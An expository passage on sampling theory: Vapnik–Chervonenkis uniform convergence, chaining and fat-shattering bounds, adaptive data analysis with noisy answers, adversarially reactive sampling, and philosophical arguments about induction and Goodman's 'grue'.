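Sauer's lemma limits the number of different groups that a family of features can pick out from a finite set of people. But the error we want to limit compares the sample with the whole population, where an infinite family may pick out infinitely many groups. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this problem by replacing the population with a second sample.

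Suppose the organisers draw k people and then draw another k in the same way. The second sample exists only in the proof, so learning theorists call it a ghost sample. If the first sample is off by at least ε on some group, fix one such group. The choice depends only on the first sample, as LORIA's *Symmetrization (where we start seeing ghost samples)* points out, so the ghost sample is an ordinary random sample as far as that group is concerned. The variance of its share is at most 1/(4k). By Chebyshev's inequality, its share is then within ε/2 of the population's with probability at least one half, as long as k is at least 2/ε². In that case the two samples differ by at least ε/2 on the group. It follows that

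P(the sample is off by ε on some group) ≤ 2 × P(the two samples differ by ε/2 on some group)

The same condition on k appears in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Symmetrization. Pessimistic VC inequality*. At ε = 0.05 it means at least 800 people.

The right-hand side no longer involves the population. We pair the first member of one sample with the first member of the other, and so on, and toss a fair coin for each pair. If it lands heads, the two people swap samples. All 2k people came from the same lottery, so swapping leaves every probability unchanged. We can treat the 2k people as fixed and the coins as the only source of chance. For one fixed group, each pair contributes −1/k, 0 or 1/k to the difference between the samples, and the coin toss determines the sign. By Hoeffding's inequality, with k independent terms in intervals of length 2/k, the probability of a difference of ε/2 or more is at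 most 2 exp(−kε²/8).

Two groups that contain the same members of the pool of 2k have the same difference for every outcome of the coins. So the union bound needs one term for each subset that the family cuts out of the pool, and there are at most S(2k) of these. Putting the factors together gives

P(the sample is off by ε on some group) ≤ 4 S(2k) exp(−kε²/8)

If d is finite, then by Sauer's lemma S(2k) grows no faster than a power of k, and the exponential factor shrinks fast enough to outweigh that growth. This gives uniform convergence, meaning that a large enough sample makes the bound as small as we like, and the required size does not depend on the population.

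The constants are poor. The table gives the sample size for ε = δ = 0.05, calculated in two ways. One column applies the union bound directly to a country of four million, using Sauer's lemma to bound the number of different groups in the country. The other uses the ghost-sample bound.

| Family | d | Counting groups in a country of four million | Ghost-sample bound, any population |
|---|---|---|---|
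| Thresholds | 1 | 3,779 | about 51,000 |
| Age bands | 2 | 6,680 | about 89,000 |
| Points systems, 2 attributes | 3 | 9,501 | about 128,000 |
| Points systems, 20 attributes | 21 | 55,510 | about 831,000 |

Thresholds actually require 738 people. Constants also differ between textbooks. Lecture notes from the University of Florida use 8 S(k) exp(−kε²/32), which would require about 223,000 people for thresholds. The ghost-sample bound for thresholds is smaller than the direct count only if the population exceeds about 10^109, so the direct count, or the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality where it applies, is the better choice for a real panel. The ghost sample matters because it proves that a fixed sample size is enough for a population of any size, even an infinite one such as an endless stream of cases.

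Conversely, if d is infinite, no sample size works for every population. Adams and Nobel (2010), in *Uniform Approximation of Vapnik-Chervonenkis Classes*, explain the finite case in another way. If d is finite, then for any population and any tolerance, the population can be divided into finitely many blocks so that, for every group in the family, the blocks lying partly inside and partly outside the group have a total share below the tolerance. The 100 age blocks did this for thresholds. Adams and Nobel use the blocks to prove uniform convergence even when the draws depend on one another, provided the draws come from a stationary process whose long-run frequencies settle at the true probabilities. Their result does not give a rate of convergence.

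### Chaining and the sharp sample size

Solving the ghost-sample bound for k gives a sample size of order (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε². Van Erven (2026) states the theorem in this form in *Machine Learning Theory 2026 Lecture 5*. The factor ln(1/ε) comes from the union bound over the pool, which ignores how similar two subsets are, even if they differ by only one person.

The previous section's example of a million features in ten clusters had the same problem, which we solved by covering ten representatives first and then the small differences from them. Chaining repeats this at finer and finer resolutions. We define the distance between two groups as the fraction of the pool on which they disagree. David Haussler proved in 1995 that, for any r, there are some (C/r)^d representatives such that every group in the family is within distance r of one of them, where C is a fixed constant. The number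 of representatives does not depend on the size of the pool. We take representatives at distance 1/2, then 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and write each group as a coarse representative plus a series of corrections.

Corrections at level j involve only about a fraction 2^(−j) of the pool, so the random error of any one of them is of order √(2^(−j)/k). The logarithm of their number is of order d × j. The union bound therefore gives a largest error at that level of order √(d/k) × √(j × 2^(−j)). Adding up √(j × 2^(−j)) over all levels gives about 4.1, however many levels there are. So the total is a constant times √(d/k), with no logarithm. Alon and colleagues credit this result to Richard Dudley's chaining method, Haussler's count and Michel Talagrand's work on random processes. Together these give the sample size

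k of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε²

The VC dimension replaces the logarithm of the number of features. The theorem doesn't specify its constant, so it shows how the required sample size grows but doesn't give a number for a particular panel.

Nothing smaller is possible in general. Suppose a country has 20 regions of equal size, and the family consists of every union of regions. Its VC dimension d is 20, since it shatters 20 people from different regions. In a random sample of k people, some regions are overrepresented by chance, and the union of those regions collects all the excess. The excess averages about 0.4 × √((d − 1)/k), which is about 17 points for a panel of 100 and 5 points for a sample of about 1,210. The union bound over all 1,048,576 unions gives 3,511 people, which is within a factor of three of 1,210. The same construction works for any family of dimension d, with a population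 made up of copies of d people whom the family shatters. The term log(1/δ) is necessary even for a single feature.

This is a worst case over populations. If 19 of the 20 regions were nearly empty, a much smaller sample would do.

### Presence in every large group

Getting at least one member from every large group again takes a smaller sample than matching proportions. Consider all age bands that contain at least 5 percent of adults. If we cut the adults into 40 blocks of 2.5 percent by age, each such band contains at least one whole block, so a sample with somebody from every block has somebody from every band. By the formula ln(M/δ)/p, that takes 268 people, while matching the proportions of all age bands within 5 points took 2,952 by the method above.

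Haussler and Emo Welzl proved the general result, the ε-net theorem, in the 1980s. In Mustafa and Varadarajan's version, if ε is small, a random sample of about (d/ε) × log(1/ε) people has a constant probability of including a member of every group with a share of at least ε. We can again count the groups with Sauer's lemma to get an explicit number for a country of four million. With 95 percent probability, a random sample of 5,538 people includes somebody from every group of at least 5 percent that a points system on 20 attributes can admit. Matching all the groups' shares within 5 points took ten times as many people.

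Chaining removed the logarithm from the sample size needed to estimate proportions, but the logarithm remains when the sample only has to include someone from every large group. Mustafa and Varadarajan report a construction by János Komlós, János Pach and Gerhard Woeginger that shows it can't be removed in general. For every VC dimension d of at least 2, the construction gives families where any set that meets all the large groups needs close to (d/ε) × log(1/ε) members, even if someone chooses the set deliberately. For d = 20, the proven minimum is about 90 percent of that size. Only families of dimension 1 always have a set of about 1/ε people that meets every large group.

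Alon and colleagues found a version for points systems in which the number of attributes does not matter. If the attributes are scaled so that everybody lies within distance 1 of the centre, then some set of order 1/(εη²) points comes within distance η of every half-space that contains at least a share ε of the population. These points need not be people, so the result doesn't provide a panel.

### Rademacher complexity

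The VC dimension ignores the population, so it can overstate how large a sample needs to be. Rademacher complexity measures how rich a family is on the sample that was drawn. We toss a fair coin for each of the k members of the sample. A feature's score is the sum of its values on the members with heads minus the sum on the members with tails, all divided by k. The Rademacher complexity is the highest score in the family, averaged over all outcomes of the coins.

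A family with one feature has a score of 0, since heads and tails balance on average. The family of all groups has a score of one half, since for every outcome of the coin flips, some group consists of exactly the people who got heads. Adding duplicates of a feature doesn't change the score. For thresholds on 738 people of different ages, the score is about 0.029.

The coins are the same as in the ghost-sample proof, and the same swapping argument shows that the largest error in either direction is, on average, at most twice the average Rademacher complexity. For thresholds this bound is about 0.06, roughly two and a half times the true average largest error of about 0.023. The ghost-sample bound, by comparison, overstates the required sample size by a factor of nearly 70. Replacing one member of the sample changes the score by at most 1/k, so one sample gives a good estimate of the average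 score. The organisers can compute the score by simulation, but only for features whose values they know for every member of the sample.

### Features with values between 0 and 1

Some features, such as trust in the courts on a scale from 0 to 1, take a range of values instead of dividing people into members and non-members. For such features, small differences in value should not count as splitting people. The fat-shattering dimension, which Michael Kearns and Robert Schapire introduced into learning theory, ignores differences smaller than a chosen scale γ. A family of features shatters people x₁, …, x_m at scale γ if there are levels r₁, …, r_m such that, for every way of labelling each person high or low, some feature f in the family has f(x_i) ≥ r_i + γ/2 for every person labelled high and f(x_i) ≤ r_i − γ/2 for every person labelled low. The levels must be the same for all labellings.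 The largest such m is the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ. For groups, it equals the VC dimension whenever γ is at most 1.

The family of all features that never fall with age shatters at most 1/γ people at scale γ. A younger person can be high while an older one is low only if the older person's level is at least γ above the younger one's, and all the levels must fit between 0 and 1. The dimension is 10 at γ = 0.1 and grows without limit as γ shrinks. A sample of 738 people is also enough for this family. The average of such a feature is the average, over all cut-offs u between 0 and 1, of the share of people whose value exceeds u. Each of those shares is the share of people above some age, so the error on the feature is at most the largest threshold error.

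The family of all features with values between 0.45 and 0.55 shatters any number of people at scale 0.1 and nobody at a larger scale. For any sample, one of these features is 0.45 for everybody in the sample and 0.55 for everybody else. If the sample is small and the population large, this feature's error is almost 0.1, and drawing more people barely reduces it. So the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ can at best guarantee an error of γ + ε, where drawing more people reduces only ε.

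Reaching that limit took nearly thirty years. In 1997, Noga Alon, Shai Ben-David, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and David Haussler proved that uniform convergence holds exactly when the dimension is finite at every scale. Their error bound was at least 10γ. A year later, Peter Bartlett and Philip Long reduced it to about 2γ, with extra logarithms in the sample size. In 2025, Roberto Colomboni, Emmanuel Esposito and Andrea Paudice removed the logarithms, but the error was still a constant greater than 1 times γ. In May 2026, Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues reached γ + ε, with extra logarithms, in *Scale-Sensitive Shattering*. They also proved that a guarantee at γ + ε, for every ε above 0, exists exactly when the dimension is finite at every scale larger than γ.

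In October 2026, Alon and colleagues achieved both at once. If d is the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ, a sample of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² is enough to bring every feature's sample average within γ + ε of its population average, whatever the population. For every γ between 0 and 1 and every d, they construct a family of features that needs a sample of this order. The sample-size formula for real-valued features is therefore the same as for groups, apart from the unavoidable error γ.

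Alon and colleagues bound the Rademacher complexity by chaining. The standard chaining bound would have given an error of 4γ, because two successive approximations to a feature, at distances of, for example, 0.06 and 0.05 from it, may be 0.11 apart, so the corrections from one approximation to the next never become small. They instead move each new approximation towards the previous one without increasing its distance from the feature. The two are then at most √(0.06² − 0.05²), or about 0.033, apart, and the corrections shrink to zero as the distances from the feature level off. They credit ChatGPT with the geometric lemma behind this step.

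The paper does not specify the constant, so its bound, like the sharp theorem for groups, cannot be used to choose the size of a real panel. The bound uses the dimension at only one scale, and a family whose behaviour at finer scales is known may need a much smaller sample, as the features that never decrease with age do. The paper approximates the family by a finite number of features, and its bound on the logarithm of that number contains the cube of log(1/ε). Whether the cube can be reduced to a single factor of log(1/ε) is still open.

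If the dimension is infinite at some scale, no sample size guarantees accurate estimates for every feature in the family, but a sample can still help to choose between two descriptions of the population, such as two demographic models. The method is to find, before the draw, the feature on which the two models disagree most, estimate its population average from the sample, and choose the model whose average is closer to the estimate. The largest error of the chosen model over the whole family is at most three times that of the other model, plus twice the error of the estimate. With 738 people, twice the error of the estimate is at most 10 points with 95 percent probability. Aiyer and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a factor below three for such a family, however many people it samples.

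## Why no sample is representative of every feature

Every sample size so far depends on a limit on either the number of features in the family or its VC dimension. If the family contains every possible group, no sample much smaller than the population is representative for all of them, because one of the groups is the sampled people themselves, who make up all of the sample but only a small part of the population.

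### A group that every sample gets wrong

For any sample of k people from a population of n, the feature "belongs to this sample" has a sample average of 1 and a population average of k/n, so the gap is 1 − k/n. For a panel of 100 from four million adults, the gap is 0.999975. Reducing the gap to ε requires a sample of at least (1 − ε)n people, which at ε = 0.05 is 3.8 million of the four million.

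This size is also sufficient. If a group has a members inside the sample and b outside it, its sample share exceeds its population share by a/k − (a + b)/n. This is largest when a = k and b = 0, where it equals 1 − k/n. The population share exceeds the sample share by the most when the group consists of everybody outside the sample, and the gap is again 1 − k/n. A sample is therefore ε-representative of all groups exactly when it contains at least (1 − ε)n people.

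This argument doesn't depend on chance, so it applies equally to a lottery, a quota sample and a hand-picked panel. A lottery is likely to represent any one group accurately if the group is named beforehand. For example, the chance that it picks exactly 100 particular people is about 1 in 10^502. But whichever 100 people it picks are also a group, and they make up the whole sample but only a tiny fraction of the country, so every draw misrepresents at least one group.

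### The converse of the Vapnik–Chervonenkis theorem

The ghost-sample proof showed that a finite VC dimension is enough for uniform convergence. The "belongs to this sample" argument proves the converse, that if the VC dimension is infinite, no sample size is enough for every population.

If a family of groups shatters sets of every size, no sample size is large enough for every population. For any sample size k, the family shatters some set of 20k people. If those people are the entire population, then for any sample of k of them, some group in the family contains the sample and nobody else. That group makes up 100% of the sample but 5% of the population, so the sample is off by 95 percentage points. For example, there is a population of 20 million for which every sample of a million is off by that much on some group.

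The convex regions in the table of VC dimensions are an ordinary-looking example of such a family. In a town whose houses all stand on the shore of a circular lake, a critic could draw the convex polygon with the sampled houses as its corners, and it would contain everybody in the sample and almost nobody else.

The theorem shows only that no single sample size works for every population. If the houses were instead scattered evenly over a square, a convex region could isolate only a small part of a large sample, so the largest error over all convex regions would shrink towards zero as the sample grew.

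### Fixed without looking

It follows that a sample can be representative only relative to a family of features that somebody fixed without looking at the sample. The timing doesn't matter, so a critic who lists features a year after the draw, without knowing who was drawn, gets the same guarantee as one who listed them the day before the draw.

Choosing a group after looking at the sample is also harmless if the group belongs to a family that the guarantee already covers, such as all the age bands. The guarantee doesn't extend to a group that a critic makes up by picking names from the sample. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue" raises a related difficulty, because whether an object is grue depends on whether somebody has already examined it.

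### Natural features with the same effect

An analyst can arrive at the feature "belongs to this sample" by asking two questions, without ever seeing the sample. This is the first example in Smith (2017), *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, a survey of what happens when researchers use the same data repeatedly. The analyst learns only the sample averages of the features they ask about. Smith considers the example in light of the objection that nobody would ever study such a feature.

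For example, suppose a feature has the value 1/2 for Anna, 1/4 for Beth, 1/8 for Carl and 1/16 for Dan, the four people in the first section's table. If a sample of two has an average of 5/16, its values add up to 5/8, and only Anna and Carl produce that total. The analyst now knows the sample and can ask about the feature "is Anna or Carl", which has an average of 1 in the sample and 1/2 in the population. In a large population, the population average would be close to 0.

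Smith concedes that this looks contrived, since the first feature hides a code in its decimal places. But an analyst restricted to yes/no features can still go badly wrong with many ordinary ones.

Suppose each person in a very large population has 738 yes/no traits and an opinion for or against a proposal, all settled by independent tosses of a fair coin. No trait says anything about the opinion. An analyst who doesn't know this draws 738 people and looks for traits that predict it:

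1. For each trait, the analyst asks how often it matches the opinion. The true answer is always 50 percent. The sample's answers scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1.8 points.
2. The analyst keeps the traits that match more than half the time. There are about 369 of them, and on average they match 51.5 percent of the time in the sample.
3. The analyst predicts each person's opinion by a majority vote of the kept traits, and asks how often this prediction is right.

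Each kept trait is only slightly off, nearly always within the 5-point margin for a sample of 738, but the majority vote adds up these small errors. For a person in the sample, about 190 of the 369 traits are expected to match, which is 5.4 more than half. The standard deviation of the number of matches is 9.6, so the vote is right for about 71 percent of the sample, compared with 50 percent of the population. For a feature fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of a 21-point error at about 1 in 10^28.

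With M traits and k people, the vote is right for a share of the sample roughly equal to the standard normal distribution function at √(M/(πk)). This is 57 percent when there are a tenth as many traits as people. Smith gives somewhat lower figures for the same example, 55 percent with a tenth as many traits and 67 percent with equally many.

A stricter screen helps less than one might expect. In Sorrell's *Theory of Replicable ML* (2025), the analyst keeps a trait only if it beats one half by at least 1/√k, which is 3.7 percentage points here. About 17 of the 738 traits pass by luck, and their majority vote is still right for about 64 percent of the sample.

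The sample size needed for this search grows in proportion to the number of traits. To keep the vote's expected error to 5 points, the sample must be about 20 times as large as the number of traits, or 20,000 people for 1,000 traits. Matching 1,000 features fixed in advance takes 2,120 people. The vote needs a larger sample because the sample itself determined which of 2^1,000 possible majority votes to use. The union bound over all those votes requires about 139,000 people.

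Contestants in machine learning competitions can do this because the organisers score each submission on hidden labels and post the score on a leaderboard. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) simulates contestants who submit random guesses, keep those that score better than chance, and then submit the majority vote of the guesses they kept. This final submission scored well above chance on the 4,000 labels used for the leaderboard, but no better than chance on 8,000 other labels.

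Real contestants who are trying to solve the problem may produce far less error than the attack can. Blum and Hardt also examined 1,785 submissions to a competition on predicting photo quality, where the leaderboard scores differed from the scores on fresh data by no more than ordinary sampling error.

### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Computer scientists call the general problem adaptive data analysis. An analyst asks for the population averages of M features and may choose each feature based on the earlier answers. A method with access to the sample must answer every question within ε of the truth, with a failure probability of at most δ. The analyst sees the answers but not the sample.

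If the method reports exact sample averages of yes/no features, a union bound still gives a finite sample size. With k people in the sample, each answer is one of k + 1 possible numbers, and the answers so far determine the next question. Over M questions, the analyst could therefore reach at most (k + 1)^M different questions, and the error is of order √(M log(k + 1)/k). *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the same bound. For 1,000 questions at an error of 0.05, the union bound requires about three million people.

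Blum and Hardt reduce the number of possible histories with a leaderboard that shows a new score only when it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Because the score can improve by that margin only a limited number of times, the error grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. However, the leaderboard estimates only the best result so far.

Drawing a fresh sample for every question also works, but takes on the order of M/ε² people, ignoring a logarithmic factor. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), Cynthia Dwork and five colleagues showed that adding random noise to the answers works with far fewer people.

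Adding noise to the answers makes it harder to tell which features the sample overstates. In the example with 738 traits, if the noise in each step 1 answer has a standard deviation of 5 points, the analyst keeps traits almost at random, and the final vote is right for about 58 percent of the sample instead of 71 percent. The noise also makes the answers less accurate, so it helps only when the sample is large enough for the added error to be small.

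The proof uses differential privacy, a concept from research on protecting personal data. A method is differentially private if replacing any one member of the sample changes the probability of any set of outcomes by at most a factor close to 1, plus a tiny allowance. Smith's survey sets out the three facts the argument needs:

- Whatever the analyst computes from private answers is still private, including the choice of the next question.
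- M private answers together reveal only about √M times as much as one.
- If the answers are private and also close to the sample averages, they are close to the population averages.

An analyst who sees only private answers about the sample is unlikely to choose a feature that fits the sample much better than the population. That can happen only if the choice depends on who is in the sample, and with private answers the analyst would be almost as likely to choose the same feature if a stranger replaced any one member.

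Let ρ be the total amount the answers may reveal. The noise must then be about √M/(kρ), where k is the sample size. Accuracy for the population requires ρ to be about ε, and the noise must also be about ε, so k is of order √M/ε².

This was the best general bound for a decade, while Moritz Hardt, Thomas Steinke and Jonathan Ullman had proved a lower bound of order √M/ε. Steinke and Ullman's proof uses fingerprinting codes, which trace a leaked copy back to its source. In the proof, accurate answers gradually reveal the members of the sample, and the method then fails on a question built around them.

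In November 2026, Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues closed the gap, apart from logarithmic factors, in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, and verified their results in the proof-checking language Lean. Their method splits the sample into blocks. It answers each question with a weighted average of the first block's members, and uses each block to check the one below it. When two neighbouring blocks disagree, the method adjusts their weights and restarts the check.

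Some nearly equal weighting of the members would provably answer all the questions correctly. Each correction makes measurable progress towards such weightings, so the corrections eventually stop. Blocks higher up need fewer corrections and so reveal less. Only the first block has to answer all M questions, which reduces the sample size needed to answer them by a factor of 1/ε.

The last column of the table leaves out constants and, except in the first row, logarithmic factors.

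| How the analyst asks and the method answers | Order of the sample size | A million questions, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions fixed in advance, exact answers | log M/ε² | 5,500 |
| Adaptive questions, a fresh sample for each | M/ε² | 400 million |
| Adaptive questions, one sample with noise | √M/ε² | 400,000 |
| Adaptive questions, blocks that check each other | √M/ε + 1/ε² | 20,400 |
| Lower bound for adaptive questions | √M/ε + 1/ε² | 20,400 |

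The lower bound assumes that each person's record has at least about as many yes/no attributes as there are questions. With fewer attributes, the sample can be smaller. Gribelyuk and colleagues also give a method that, apart from factors that grow with the logarithm of M, needs on the order of √(log R)/ε² people, where R is the number of possible records. For 20 yes/no attributes, √(log R) is only 3.7. But such methods must work through every possible record, which soon becomes impossible as attributes are added. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast method can answer many more than k² questions.

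The number of rounds can matter more than the number of questions. A round is a batch of questions that the analyst chooses before seeing the answer to any of them. The majority vote takes only two rounds, however many traits it tests. Dwork and colleagues gave a fast method whose error over r rounds is of order √(r log M/k). It doesn't need to be told where each round ends. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) points out that an analyst who knows r in advance can calculate an upper bound on the error before starting.

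Adding noise to answers computed from reserved data need not hide real findings. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) reports two experiments in which an analyst selected attributes and built a classifier, repeatedly checking it against the same reserved data. When the attributes were unrelated to the labels, exact answers made a useless classifier look accurate, but noisy answers did not. When some attributes did predict the labels, the analyst still found a good classifier using noisy answers.

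A fixed rule, such as rounding every answer, is simpler than a randomised method but fails sooner against an analyst with unlimited computing power. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that any method without randomness fails against such an analyst after on the order of k log k questions, while randomised methods work for about k².

In the simplest case, the method uses only the feature's values on the sample. The analyst knows the rule, so they can work out its answer for every possible sample. The analyst starts with a small group and adds people one at a time until it contains everybody. At some point, some possible samples would give answers above one half and others below. Asking about the group at that point rules out at least a tenth of the possible samples, whatever the answer.

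Once only one possible sample is left, the analyst asks about two features, "belongs to this sample" and "belongs to the population". Every member of the sample has both features, so the method must give the same answer for both, and at least one answer is wrong. Against an analyst with limited computing power, a fixed rule can do as well as a random one, as long as secure pseudorandom generators exist.

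All these results assume that the sample's members are drawn independently. If they are correlated, the analyst can find a feature that the sample misrepresents after far fewer questions. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (2025) studies this case. According to Cohen and colleagues, its lower bound limits even randomised methods to about k questions under natural conditions.

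### Populations that react to the sample

In adaptive data analysis, the analyst changes the features while the population stays the same. The population can also change in response to the sample while the family of features stays fixed. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a navigation app that samples drivers to estimate traffic and then sends drivers down the roads that look empty. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) stresses that such feedback can invalidate the usual guarantees even when nobody intends harm.

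*The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (Ben-Eliezer and Yogev, 2019) models the problem as a game. An opponent sends numbers one at a time, and the sampler randomly decides whether to keep each one. The opponent sees the decision before choosing the next number. The opponent starts with the range from 0 to 1 and always sends the midpoint of the current range. If the sampler keeps the number, the opponent moves to the upper half of the range, and otherwise to the lower half.

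| Number sent | Sampler keeps it? | Next range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | yes | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | no | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | yes | 0.3125 to 0.375 |
| 0.34375 | no | 0.3125 to 0.34375 |

Each new number is larger than every number in the sample and smaller than every number the sampler rejected, so the sample always consists of the smallest numbers sent. In the table, the numbers that are 0.3125 or less are exactly the sample. This threshold is therefore the worst possible feature, even though it comes from a family of VC dimension 1.

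Each step of the attack halves the range, so the attack needs ever finer numbers. For a finite list of M groups, Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove that a sample of 2(ln M + ln(2/δ))/ε² is large enough against any opponent. The result applies to reservoir sampling, which keeps the first k arrivals and then lets each later one replace a random member with probability k/i, where i is its position in the whole stream. Thresholds on age in days, up to 120 years, give about 43,800 groups. At ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 11,500 people, compared with 738 when the population can't react to the sample.

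For infinite families, the relevant measure is the Littlestone dimension, which Nick Littlestone introduced in 1988 to study learning from a sequence of examples. It can be described using a questioner who names one person at a time, hears whether that person is in a hidden group, and may use the earlier answers to choose the next person. The dimension is the largest number of rounds the questioner can plan so that every possible sequence of answers fits some group in the family.

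The VC dimension requires the questioner to name all the people at the start, so it can never be larger than the number of rounds possible when the questioner picks people one at a time. For thresholds the difference is large. With 43,800 thresholds, a questioner who always picks the middle of the remaining ages can continue for 15 rounds, and with thresholds at every real number there is no limit. The opponent in the table uses the same halving strategy.

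Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues proved that a fixed sample size is enough against every opponent exactly when the Littlestone dimension is finite. If that dimension is d, a sample of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² suffices, which is the earlier formula with the Littlestone dimension in place of the VC dimension. *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (2026) uses this result to show that a learning method can work from a random part of a sequence and still do well on all of it.

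How much larger the sample must be when the population can react to the draw therefore depends on the family of features. For lines in the plane, the VC and Littlestone dimensions are of the same order, so the sample hardly needs to grow. Points systems on numerical attributes include all thresholds, so their Littlestone dimension is infinite and no fixed sample size is enough. If the organiser closes the register before the draw, the population can no longer react, and the VC dimension again determines the sample size.

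## Two philosophical arguments about features nobody listed

Two disputes in philosophy concern features that nobody listed before a random draw. The first is about induction, which means reaching conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. The second is about randomised trials, in which researchers decide by lot which patients receive a treatment. In both, one side argues that a random draw probably gives a close match on any given feature, and the other replies that the number of features is unlimited.

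### The Williams–Stove argument for induction

In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what justifies induction. *The Problem of Induction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out his problem as a dilemma. A deductive proof is impossible, because unobserved cases might differ from observed ones. An argument from the past success of induction is circular, because it relies on induction.

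Donald Cary Williams, in *The Ground of Induction* (1947), and David Stove, in *The Rationality of Induction* (1986), looked for a way out through mathematics. Mathematics can't show that induction always succeeds, but it might show that induction probably succeeds. Campbell and Franklin (2004), in *Randomness and the Justification of Induction*, defend the argument, which has five steps:

1. If 99 of the 100 balls in a barrel are red and you know nothing else relevant, you should be 99 percent confident that the next ball out will be red.
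2. Most large samples closely match their population on a given feature, whatever the population's share of that feature.
3. The cases we have observed are a large sample.
4. By the reasoning of step 1, with samples in place of balls, our sample probably matches its population.
5. If the sample matches the population, the population matches the sample. So the population's share is probably close to the one we observed.

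If 950 of 1,000 observed ravens are black, then probably about 95 percent of all ravens are black.

Step 2 is a theorem, because Hoeffding's inequality also limits the fraction of possible samples that differ from their population by more than a given margin. For any one feature, at least 98.6 percent of all samples of 1,000 are within 5 percentage points of their population. *An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* states Stove's version with stricter numbers, in which at least 99 percent of samples of 250,000 are within 1 point. Chebyshev's inequality gives that sample size, but by Hoeffding's inequality 26,492 is enough.

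### Samples that nobody drew by lot

Nobody picked the observed ravens at random. In a 1987 review of Stove's book, Marcus Giaquinto imagined that many non-black ravens live in remote regions where people rarely see them. Our sample would then probably be unrepresentative, even though most possible samples are representative. Indurkhya (1990), in *Some remarks on the rationality of induction*, likewise objects that Stove's proof depends on an unstated assumption about randomness.

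Campbell and Franklin reply that we don't need evidence that the sample is unbiased, as long as we have no reason to think it biased. Suppose a dog fetches a ball from the barrel with 99 red balls. We should expect a red ball. Somebody might have trained the dog to avoid red, but they might equally have trained it to avoid another colour, and such mere possibilities cancel out. They also compare two inferences. The first is that most large samples drawn at random match their population, so this random sample probably does. The second is that most large samples match their population, so this large sample probably does. They see no way to accept the first and reject the second.

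A lottery makes all samples equally likely, so the fraction of samples that match is also the chance of drawing one. Without a lottery, the fraction only counts possibilities, and the reasoner has to rely on ignorance to treat it as a probability. The paper on Stove's argument illustrates this with an urn that has 999 white balls in one compartment and a single black ball in another. Somebody who knows that the next ball will come from the black ball's compartment shouldn't expect a white one, although 99.9 percent of the balls are white. The paper proves that the inference is sound for a reasoner with excellent reasons to believe that, if the balls are numbered with the white ones first, the draw is equally likely to produce any number. For induction, this means having reason to think that our way of observing the world doesn't favour unrepresentative samples. A lottery provides such a reason,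 but it isn't obvious that ignorance does.

Campbell and Franklin accept that some samples need more care. Swans are white in some places and black in others, and political opinions vary between suburbs, so a sample from one place may mislead. They think testing the specific gravity of a new substance doesn't need this care, because the laws of physics have not varied from place to place. But we know only from earlier inductions which subjects vary by place.

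### What happens after we look at the sample

The philosopher Patrick Maher raised a different objection in 1996. Even if a sample is likely to match its population before anyone looks at it, it may not be likely to match once someone has looked.

For example, suppose a fair coin decided whether each of 100,000 ravens was black or white. Before we look, there is a more than 99.8 percent chance that the share of black ravens in a random sample of 1,000 is within 5 percentage points of the share in the population. We then find that 950 of the 1,000 are black. The coin flips for the other 99,000 ravens were independent of these, so about half of those ravens are white, and the population is about 50.5 percent black. The sample is almost certainly off by more than 40 points. Step 4 was correct before the observation and false after it, even though a lottery drew the sample.

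A defender can reply, using Campbell and Franklin's principle, that anyone who knows about the coins has a positive reason to distrust such a sample, and anyone who doesn't should trust it. But there is more than one way to represent ignorance. If we treat every possible assignment of colours to the 100,000 ravens as equally likely, we have in effect assumed that a coin toss decided each raven's colour. If we instead treat every possible share of black ravens as equally likely, a sample with 950 black ravens makes it almost certain that the population's share is within 5 points of 95 percent. Ignorance alone doesn't favour either assumption, though the first makes learning from samples impossible and the second makes it easy.

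Hoeffding's inequality avoids this difficulty because it describes the random drawing of samples and holds for any population. To find the probability that the particular sample we drew is representative, we also need some view of which populations were plausible before we drew it.

### Grue

Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue" raises a problem even for somebody who accepts every step so far. An object is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before that date. Suppose a jeweller has examined 1,000 of the world's 100,000 emeralds, all before the date, and all were green and therefore also grue. The Williams–Stove argument then leads to the conclusion that nearly all emeralds are green, but also that nearly all are grue, which would make nearly all the unexamined ones blue. Oseroff (2017), in *A brief response to Dr Eugene Earnshaw*, presses this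 objection and traces the charge that the argument proves too much back to 1947 reviews of Williams's book.

The two conclusions can't both be true. If 95 percent of emeralds were green and 95 percent were grue, at least 90 percent would be both. But only emeralds examined before the date can be both, and they make up 1 percent of the total.

To see where the argument fails, suppose that all emeralds are in fact green. There are two ways to read step 2:

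- The jeweller's 1,000 emeralds stay the examined ones, whichever sample we consider. The grue emeralds are then exactly those 1,000, or 1 percent of the population. Most samples contain about ten of them and so match the population. The jeweller's sample contains all of them and is the great exception.
- Whichever sample we consider counts as the examined one. Every sample is then entirely grue, while the population is 1 percent grue, so no sample matches.

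Step 2 is true on the first reading, but our sample is one of the unrepresentative ones, and step 2 is false on the second reading. Either way, the definition of "grue" includes the feature "belongs to this sample".

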